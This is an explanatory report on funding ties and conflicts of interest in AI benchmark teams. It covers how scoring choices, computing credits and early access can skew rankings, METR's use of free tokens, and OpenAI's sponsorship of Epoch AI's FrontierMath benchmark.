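# Funding ties and conflicts of interest in academic AI benchmark teams

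## What a benchmark team decides, and what counts as a conflict of interest

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. University groups build many of the well-known ones. These groups often depend on money, computing credits, access to new models and, later, jobs from the companies whose models they rank. Medicine has had a similar arrangement for decades, with drug companies paying for research on their own drugs, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from there. A tie to a company can change a result only where somebody has a choice to make, so this section describes the many choices that go into a benchmark score before defining a conflict of interest.

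### What the scores are for

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies of AI testing, describes a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics. Each item in a test dataset pairs an input, such as an exam question, with the answer the model should give. The metric turns the model's answers into a score, usually a single number. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by those scores. A submitter is a company or group whose model appears in the ranking, even if the benchmark team tested the model on its own initiative.

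Many teams also keep a held-out set of test items that submitters cannot see. A model trained on the questions can repeat the answers from memory, which makes its score a poor guide to how it would do on new ones. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published online before 5 September 2021, but none published later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has built a programme around this precaution. Companies and universities submit their models, NIST runs them on data it never releases, and the scores go on a public leaderboard.

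Companies care about benchmark scores because other people act on them. A high score attracts customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks now also help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. In its January 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expected good evaluation practice to inform purchasing too, but conceded that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Occasionally a score redirects the whole field. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), John Pavlus recounts how a neural network set off the deep learning boom in 2012 by beating its rivals on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark.

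In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 different benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Companies therefore have a wide choice of tests to advertise, and a benchmark team that wants its work noticed has a reason to please them. Academics also no longer dominate benchmark development. Across the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For those published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%.

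### From idea to ranking

GPQA Diamond is a useful benchmark to follow through the process because so little about it looks open to judgement. It has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Baack and colleagues list it among the few benchmarks in widespread use. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, has pointed out that the best models now do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them.

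A team starts by choosing its tasks. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark by machine. However, government evaluators from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warn in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation pulls teams towards testing what a machine can score instead of what they set out to measure. Subject and difficulty also affect the results. More chemistry questions help the model that is better at chemistry, and a question that every model gets right doesn't change the ranking.

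The team also chooses the prompt, the text that presents each question to the model. Epoch AI compared four public software packages for running GPQA Diamond and found that no two used the same setup. Some told the model to think step by step, and one asked only for a final letter. Their default settings for temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average score varied between 74% and 80%. Epoch did not count that as a real difference, and a rough calculation shows why. If a model's true accuracy is 77% and the questions are independent, the standard error on 198 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. But leaderboards still publish the score, and a team could choose any of those settings in good faith and get a result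 up to six points higher or lower.

The choice of tools has a larger effect on scores. On harder benchmarks the model works as an agent, taking many steps using a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding problems, switching the scaffold changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. No choice of scaffold is neutral. Using one standard scaffold makes models comparable, while using each company's own product shows what its model can do at its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sensibly requires identical scoring for every model but lets prompts and settings vary with the aim of the test, so the team still has to choose them.

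The team also decides how long a model's answers can be, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The larger gpt-oss model needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA Diamond properly. A team that sets a lower limit will cut off some answers and mark them wrong.

Scoring often requires judgment. For GPQA Diamond, a short script searches each reply for the chosen letter, and someone has to decide which phrasings count. Other benchmarks use a second language model to mark the replies, and the choice of model can shift scores noticeably. Teams also have to decide how to treat failed requests, and Epoch has used two defensible rules that produce different scores. In its experiments on companies that host models, it retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. On its public results page, it normally clears all such errors before reporting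 a score.

The team also picks which models to include and how to access them. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-percentage-point gap on one agent benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. Choosing how to access a model is harder with a held-out set, because the developer's own service is often the most faithful way to run the model but offers weaker guarantees about what happens to the questions. Timing also matters because outside hosts tend to serve new models with bugs that they fix later, so a team that publishes in launch week may report a lower score than it would have found a month later.

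Reported scores sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of trouble with the computing environments. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from about 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on the 23 missing problems. Readers can account for this only if they know about the omission. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts to replicate the results, and no more than ten had repeated their runs or reported statistical significance.

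None of this makes scores arbitrary. Epoch found that the GPQA Diamond scores developers publish for their own models match those from independent runs. But a team makes dozens of these decisions, most of them where outsiders can't see them, and many could reasonably go either way.

### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest in research ethics comes from Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) describes it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary one. In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, adopted a close variant. Its definition, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, covers any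 circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest.

The primary interest is the purpose of the work. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for a benchmark team it is a fair and accurate measurement. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. Most of these are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Because the definition requires only a risk of undue influence, a conflict exists as soon as circumstances create that risk, whether or not a secondary interest actually influences a decision.

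That separates a conflict from bias, which is a skew in the judgement or the result itself. Bias may follow from a conflict or from something else, and the person who has it may not know. For that reason, the Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* ranks unintentional bias as potentially a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, which is a breach of the rules of research, such as inventing data. When a researcher lets a gift decide a result, the National Academies committee no longer treats the matter as mainly a conflict of interest. Such a case may call for an investigation rather than disclosure or a change of role.

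Many policies tell professionals to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, thought this a mistake. Every conflict is partly a matter of appearances, because outsiders cannot see motives and have to judge by circumstances. Contrasting "apparent" conflicts with "actual" ones implies that a conflict becomes real only once someone has been corrupted. It also allows accusations based only on ignorance. Thompson's test is whether a reasonable person with the relevant facts and past experience of similar cases would see a substantial risk.

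Researchers often reply that people should judge their results rather than their funding. The committee answers that most readers cannot judge the results, and that those who can may do so too late. The researchers' argument is stronger for benchmarks than for drug trials, since anyone with the questions, the scripts and enough computing power can rerun a public benchmark in far less time than it takes to repeat a trial. It is much weaker when the team keeps a held-out set, because keeping the test secret from submitters also prevents outsiders from checking the team's work, so readers have to trust the team.

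Policies concentrate on financial interests because money is easier to count than ambition, and so easier to regulate fairly. Neither Thompson nor the committee thinks money corrupts more. People disagree about how far policies should go beyond financial interests. The US Office of Research Integrity holds that non-financial conflicts occur throughout academic life. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects from a lawyer's standpoint that once intellectual commitments count, every possible source of bias becomes a conflict and the term is no longer useful. He would keep to the legal sense, in which a person has a duty to serve someone or perform a role, and also has incentives or divided loyalties that encourage a breach of that duty. For benchmark teams, a workable conflict policy would cover ties that somebody can write down, such as a job offer, a shared paper or a student's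 internship. Convictions about which kind of model is best are better handled by checking the work.

Institutions have interests of their own. A university may own shares in a spin-off company or hope for another donation, and its motives are even harder to discern than a person's. The committee still worries more about a consulting fee that raises one professor's income than about a grant that a department receives and the university oversees. A company's sponsorship of one project can also lead people to doubt colleagues who had no part in it.

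The committee judges how serious a conflict is by the likelihood of undue influence and the possible harm. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Benchmark teams seem most exposed on discretion. The committee wrote of "innumerable, wide-ranging, and often hidden decisions" to describe the work of a clinical trial's lead investigator, but the description fits the person who sets up a leaderboard just as well.

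### Two invented cases

Suppose a university team accepts $100,000 in computing credits from a company. It publishes its questions, prompts and scoring script before it runs any model. The company's model ranks first, and a group elsewhere repeats the evaluation and gets the same ranking. The scores are sound and nobody has done anything wrong, yet the team has had a conflict of interest since it accepted the credits. Publishing early and allowing an outside check made the conflict less severe without removing it. The rerun confirms the scores, but it doesn't test whether the team chose questions that suited its sponsor.

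A second team accepts no outside support, and none of its members wants a job in industry. They test their scoring script only on the model they use every day, whose responses always end with "Answer:" and a letter. A rival model usually puts its choice in the middle of a sentence, so the script misses 12 of its correct answers out of 198 questions. This lowers the rival's score by six points and moves it down the ranking. The result is biased, but the team has no conflict of interest. If a member noticed the fault and hid it, that would be misconduct, even though no company had paid for it.

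A funding statement would alert readers to the first team but not the second, whose mistake would be found only if someone read the transcripts. A benchmark team therefore needs both a funding statement and a review of its transcripts.

### Why universities depend on companies

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are expensive to run, and teams usually run a benchmark like GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times to get a stable average. Companies also own nearly all the models worth testing. Industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to figures that Eriksson and colleagues cite. They also repeat a warning that academics who keep building data-hungry benchmarks will depend more and more on industry's infrastructure. Other funders could pay for the computing, but only the company that made an unreleased model can give access to it.

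## Compute grants, free credits and early access

In-kind support is computing credits, free model use, early access or staff time that a company gives instead of money. Teams can easily leave it out of a funding statement because the university receives no money. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) lists "in-kind access to compute or models" alongside research funding, company shares and past jobs. Authors have to declare such ties whether or not they believe the ties affected the research.

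Credits are the simplest form of support. A company gives a team a balance and deducts the price of each request the team sends to a model through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. Cloud credits work the same way for rented computers. A company may also waive the charge for a certain number of tokens, raise a team's rate limit (the cap on requests in a given time), or let it test a model before release. Help from engineers is harder to price. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a bug in their logging software that took months to fix even though they could contact the software's engineers directly.

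### What an evaluation costs

A Princeton team runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ranks AI agents on tasks such as fixing code and changing airline bookings. For their paper, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. An average evaluation cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate websites. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. About $1,000 went on runs that the team had to discard because one benchmark's official agent code contained examples from the test itself.

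Many studies cost far less. The API bill for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* was about $70. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark paper by employees of the software company Iterate.ai, reports a bill of $245.99, which the company paid in full without credits, discounts or early access from any model vendor. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a more expensive test, in which running six frontier models on simulated robot tasks took about 99,000 API calls and cost $4,936. *The Price of Progress* (2025) links such costs to the rise of private testing firms like Artificial Analysis, which can afford to evaluate many models when small academic groups cannot.

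In a hypothetical case, a university team tests 12 models on a benchmark of 500 tasks, with three runs per task at $0.80 a run. The 18,000 runs cost $14,400, or $1,200 per model. If companies provide credits for five of the models, the team saves $6,000 and pays $8,400.

### What the published terms say

OpenAI offers academic and nonprofit researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last for 12 months and would not quite pay for one model in the example. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $20,000 for six months, but it concentrates on biology and the life sciences. Anthropic has also run a separate programme of free credits for AI safety and alignment research. Google's Gemini Academic Program provides credits and higher rate limits. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists "Evaluations and benchmarks" first among the research areas the company particularly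 wants to support.

None of the three companies' published terms gives the sponsor a publication veto, meaning a right to stop, delay or edit results. OpenAI welcomes research on its API in its *Sharing & publication policy*, but says it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse. Anthropic's rules for AI for Science, last updated in August 2026, have no clause on publishing results. Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, which cover its cloud credits, have no such clause either.

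Recipients of Anthropic's science credits let the company use their names, photographs and voices in advertising worldwide, forever and without further notice, except where the law forbids it. They also agree to take part in surveys and interviews. If a benchmark author accepted these credits, Anthropic could use that person's photograph to advertise a model the author ranks. OpenAI says only that it may want to highlight a researcher's work.

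Researchers cannot count on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to renew their support. OpenAI does not extend its grants, and according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, anyone who needs more must apply again and can include details of their progress. Google says it grants and removes Gemini credits "at Google's discretion", and Anthropic reserves the right to cancel its whole programme. Although none of the companies makes renewal depend on favourable results, they do not promise to ignore unfavourable ones.

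Early access has separate, looser terms. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), participants could use the models only for safety research, and the company could review their prompts and withdraw features without notice.

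### How support can affect a ranking without a bribe

A leaderboard team needs new credits whenever companies release new models, so it keeps going back to the same few donors. Even if no company makes a threat, a researcher who plans to reapply may soften the description of a result that embarrasses a donor, or check it more carefully than a flattering one. A $1,000 grant probably has little influence of this kind, because a university could replace it. Early access is more worrying because only the developer can give it.

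The prospect of free credits can put pressure on a benchmark team before it receives any. In January 2026, a user named ofirpress wrote on the forum Hacker News that model developers usually agree to give free credits only once a benchmark is "pretty popular". That gives a new team one more reason to build a test that developers will want to advertise.

Credits also let a team test some models more thoroughly than others. In HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models were more accurate with another called SeeAct. One evaluation with SeeAct and GPT-5 cost $171, and one with Browser-Use and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. A team with free access to one company's models might try both scaffolds on those and only one on everyone else's. A team that can afford to test a model at two reasoning settings can also report the better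 result, which may not come from the higher setting. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher setting left accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Higher rate limits can have a similar effect. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some agents fail silently when they hit a limit, and the scoring software then records the failure as a wrong answer. If one company raises a team's limit and its rivals don't, the rivals' models may be marked wrong more often for this reason. A careful team would catch these errors by checking its logs.

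The number of attempts matters most when a team reports the best result. Suppose the team in the invented example has credits for five models but only $2,800 of its own money. One pass through the 500 tasks costs $400, so it runs the seven unsponsored models once each and the five sponsored ones three times each. It counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A sponsored model with a 40% chance of solving each task on each try will fail all three tries with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so it scores about 78%, while an equally good unsponsored model scores about 40%.

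This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If a model always solves the same 200 tasks and never solves the other 300, it scores 40% however often it tries. Real models fall between these two cases, so the sponsored models would still gain an advantage, though usually a smaller one.

A team might instead publish each model's best complete run. For the model with a 40% chance on every task, the standard error of one run is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The best of three such runs is on average about 0.85 standard errors, or just under two points, above the model's true score. That difference could move the model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. Averaging the three runs removes the advantage. The unsponsored models' single-run scores would still be less precise, but the imprecision could move them up the ranking as easily as down.

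Free use can also reveal test questions. A company receives every question that a team sends through its service, whether or not the team pays, but payment often affects what the company may do with them. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), the company uses prompts and responses from the unpaid service to improve its products and models, and human reviewers may read them. It doesn't use data from the paid service this way. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the same protection as paying users even when they pay nothing.

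OpenAI does not train on API data by default, but it gives some customers free usage if they share their data. According to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations that share their traffic can get up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models. OpenAI also processes up to seven shared evaluations a week at no charge. The shared data can inform "future evaluation and training of models". A benchmark team that accepted either offer while testing OpenAI's models on held-out questions would be giving OpenAI those questions in return for free usage.

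A provider that grants credits to a benchmark team knows which account the team uses. In reply to ofirpress, another Hacker News user asked whether a company would treat requests from that account "with care". A third user pointed out that Artificial Analysis runs "mystery shopper" checks as well as using its ordinary API keys. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that a company had given a benchmark special treatment. Paying teams face the same risk if the company recognises their accounts, but a team can open a new paid account without saying what it is for.

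Some models may be missing from a ranking because nobody pays to test them. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as their whole evaluation, so they tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. OpenAI is the only model developer they thank for API credits. The omission is not a sign of favouritism, since Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens against $10 for GPT-5, and the team disclosed both the omission and the credits. But credits from Anthropic might have allowed them to test Opus 4.1.

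The same thing could happen in the invented example. If the team insists on three runs per model and has $6,000 of its own, it can pay for only five of the seven unsponsored models. The ranking would then include every sponsored model but leave out two unsponsored ones that might have ranked above some of them.

### METR and the free tokens

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It isn't a university group, but university teams also have to decide what support to accept from AI companies. METR says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" but uses "significant free tokens". It depends on donations but refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and it has a separate conflict-of-interest policy.

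A theft gave outsiders some idea of how large free credit grants can be. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and spent three weeks using about $600,000 worth of credits, which a model developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so many tokens, and it had no natural spending limit because it wasn't paying. Few university groups could afford to lose that much computing without noticing. The figure covers only what the attackers used, so METR's own consumption may be higher or lower.

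METR gives no argument for its position, but a reasonable one is that tokens only provide access to the model being tested. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if METR paid list price to do so, its donors' money would go to the companies it assesses. Tokens also cannot pay salaries or rent. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) state that credits have "no cash value" and that customers cannot sell or transfer them.

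The opposing argument is that free tokens are income because they replace spending. An organisation that would otherwise have bought $100,000 of tokens can spend that money on staff instead. If it could not have bought them, the free tokens let it do work it would have had to drop. A ban on resale doesn't change this, just as a free office has value to a charity that can't sublet it. METR uses its tokens for "evaluations, research, and engineering", which goes well beyond testing the donor's model.

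The access argument seems right for tokens that METR uses to test the supplier's own model. It doesn't apply to tokens used for engineering or for studying something else with that model, which save METR money just as free software or office space would. University teams receive similar help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which opened for applications in November 2026, gives approved researchers three free subscriptions for up to a year. Computer scientists are eligible whether or not they test OpenAI's models.

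Free tokens can create a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition, whatever they are called. METR's statement is accurate if "funding" means money, and METR mentions the tokens in the same sentence. Readers could judge the tie better if METR also published the tokens' approximate value by company and purpose.

Access can influence an evaluator even when tokens are not the issue. METR conducted its early pilot evaluations under non-disclosure agreements, and has said that the companies provided non-public access and computing credits. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected how it designed the project. One result was that it offered participants a "silent exit option". This is unusually direct evidence that dependence can shape an evaluation's design,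 but it doesn't show that METR reached a more favourable conclusion about any company.

### Public sources of computing

Public programs can replace some company support. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which combined government computing with contributions from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A benchmark team that gets credits this way receives them through a public agency, but some still come from companies whose models it may be ranking.

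The main European and British schemes offer time on publicly funded supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, allocates time on machines across Europe. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. National bodies also allocate time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents, received time on the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany from the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing.

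These machines are most useful for testing models with public weights, which a team can download and run without the developer seeing the questions. They cannot run the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights. To test those models, a team needs a grant it can spend on API access. A Swiss National Science Foundation grant paid the $70 bill for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. In the $14,400 example, a public grant of $6,000 would replace the companies' credits entirely. The team would then pay the companies as a customer, and the companies would have no grant of credits to renew or withdraw.

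## Sponsorship, ownership and secrecy: the FrontierMath case

Besides giving a team computing credits to run a test it has already designed, a company can pay for the test itself. The company and the team then have to agree on who owns the questions, who may read them, whether the team may name its sponsor, and who decides which results to publish. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for, is the best-documented example of how such terms affect trust in a score. Epoch AI, the nonprofit that built it, is not a university group, but any university team planning an expensive benchmark could face the same choices.

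### Four rights a sponsor may get for its money

Ownership determines who can share the test. A team that owns its questions can license them to every company on the same terms, or show them to an outside reviewer to check for errors. If the sponsor owns the questions, the team needs its permission to do either. Ownership alone doesn't change scores, and a sponsor could own a test without reading it.

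A company's access to the questions and answers does more to weaken its score as evidence. The company can train a model on them. Even if it doesn't, its engineers can test each new version of a model on the questions and keep the changes that raise the score. The finished model may then do better on that test than on new problems of the same kind, an advantage unavailable to a rival that never saw the questions.

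Keeping the sponsorship secret makes the scores harder to judge, even though it doesn't change them. Readers who know that the top-ranked company paid for the test can ask how much of the test it saw, and can wait for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The people who write the questions also can't refuse to work for a sponsor they don't know about.

Control over publication affects which scores the public sees. Suppose a team tests a sponsor's models five times in a year and the sponsor blocks the two worst results. The three published scores may all be accurate, but they make the models look better than all five would. Drug trials have a long history of disputes over contract clauses that give sponsors this control.

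As FrontierMath's sponsor, OpenAI owned the problems, could read nearly all of them, and kept its role secret for a time, but it had no veto over results. A sponsor can have any of these rights without the others.

### From the launch to the apology

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written its problems, which were all new and unpublished. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A program checks the final answer, so nobody has to read a proof. The leading models of the time solved less than 2% of the problems.

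Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders for the full version before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.

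Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. For about six weeks, the public therefore believed FrontierMath was a private test that no AI company had seen.

At the launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2%. Epoch added a sentence to its paper the same day thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions, so a reader could easily have taken the support for an ordinary research grant.

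In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had been working without knowing about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding sooner, as reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, but said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. He also mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen.

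That set didn't exist yet, as Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said publicly. The Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, who was collecting the statements as they appeared, added the correction. A few days later Epoch said it was finalising 50 problems for the set. OpenAI would own these too and receive the questions, but Epoch would keep the solutions.

### What Epoch owed the mathematicians

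The contributors had also signed non-disclosure agreements, which covered only the problems. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the LessWrong post that The Decoder summarised. They kept the questions secret to prevent leaks to AI companies, but one such company already had copies.

The contract's non-disclosure clause only partly excuses this. It explains why the public didn't know about OpenAI, but not why so many of the mathematicians didn't know that any AI company was involved. Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

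The omission took a decision away from the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems. Some mathematicians might write a question for a public measure of AI but refuse to write one for a single company's use. Others might accept a modest fee from a nonprofit but want more from OpenAI. They need to know who will fund and use the problems before they start, because they can't take a problem back once the company has read it. The omission didn't make FrontierMath a worse test, since a problem is equally hard whoever pays for it.

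Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. A university team that recruits its own students to write questions owes them at least the same disclosure. A sponsor may have a fair reason to keep its name from the public until a launch, but it can still let contributors know. FrontierMath's contributors had already agreed to keep the questions secret, and Epoch could have negotiated permission to tell them the sponsor's name in confidence too.

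### Whether the 25% was real

OpenAI denied using the problems to improve its models. In a statement that bruce reproduced, Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing o3's training data and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on held-out problems.

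Critics replied that outsiders had no way to check. Gary Marcus, an AI sceptic, told Fortune that OpenAI should reveal how far it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer attacked Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. Romer argued that a scientist whose colleagues catch him lying loses his career, but a technology company in a winner-take-all race only needs a lie to last until it has an unbeatable lead. He also thought the planned held-out set gave only an illusion of protection, because if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve those 50 problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same.

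Romer was right that withholding the solutions makes cheating harder without preventing it. But he had no evidence that OpenAI had cheated, and he wrongly predicted that the company would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of AI benchmarks, puts the objection more modestly, arguing that nobody should assume OpenAI's reported gains reflect equally large gains in general ability until others have confirmed them on new problems. That was a sensible position given what the public knew in early 2025.

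The verbal promise was weak for two reasons. As Besiroglu described it, it covered only training, so OpenAI could have used the problems to compare versions of a model without breaking it. And if the two sides had later disagreed about its terms, neither would have had a text to refer to. A written promise would have given a whistleblower or a court definite terms to cite, though it would not have let anyone see inside OpenAI's training runs. *AILuminate* (2025), on a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists stronger precautions, including signed agreements and a licence that forbid developers to train on the sample questions, and a rule against giving them the evaluation set.

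Picking the luckiest version of a model could not have produced the jump to 25%. OpenAI's test used 180 problems. If a model's true accuracy is 2%, the standard error on that many problems is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 180), or about one percentage point. The best of ten equally good versions would score on average about 1.5 standard errors above their true accuracy, or under 4%. Either o3 was much better at mathematics than earlier models or OpenAI had used the problems far more heavily than it admitted.

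On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, which OpenAI had just released. The model scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. This lower score doesn't prove that the December figure was false, because the two runs differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs and suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing per problem, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

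The change of problems probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later 290 problems included all the earlier ones, a model that solved only those 45 would still score 15.5%. The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, said that the public o3 was "a different model" and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*).

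Outsiders couldn't simply repeat the December run because the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI kept its sponsorship secret and had access that its rivals lacked, but that doesn't prove the 25% score was false. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) still presents FrontierMath as an example of gaming the benchmark system, which goes beyond the available evidence.

### What the held-out problems reveal

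Later OpenAI models offer a better test of whether access helps, because Epoch can compare their scores on problems OpenAI has seen with their scores on the rest. In 2025 Epoch completed Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI had also commissioned. Two are public, OpenAI has the questions and solutions to 28, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. Romer feared that OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the held-out questions in advance. It can no longer do this for Tier 4 unless it recovers the questions from the requests Epoch sends when it tests a model.

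Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once, and five of those eight were held out from OpenAI. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of those OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, one would expect the model to do better on those than on the held-out ones.

The results on the original problems, known as Tiers 1–3, are less reassuring. OpenAI has all 290 private questions and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the questions for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% on the rest. Epoch found neither this difference nor the one on Tier 4 statistically significant. But with only 53 solutions held back, the standard error of the difference is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53), or about 7.5 points,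 so a real ten-point advantage could easily go undetected.

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath hasn't guaranteed it first place. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath’s toughest problems*.

Secrecy also made errors in the questions harder to find. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Few outsiders could have caught these mistakes earlier, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. A held-out test requires some secrecy, but a team that owns its questions can choose its own reviewers. The old mistakes could also help to detect leaks, since a model that kept giving the same wrong answers as the old key would probably have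 seen that key.

### What Epoch discloses now

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current results page, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch's announcement of the GPT-5.4 results also gave the exact number of questions and solutions OpenAI holds. This is more useful than a general acknowledgement because readers can work out how much of a score rests on problems the sponsor has seen. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, repeats the funding and access notice, so people who never visit Epoch's site can see it too.

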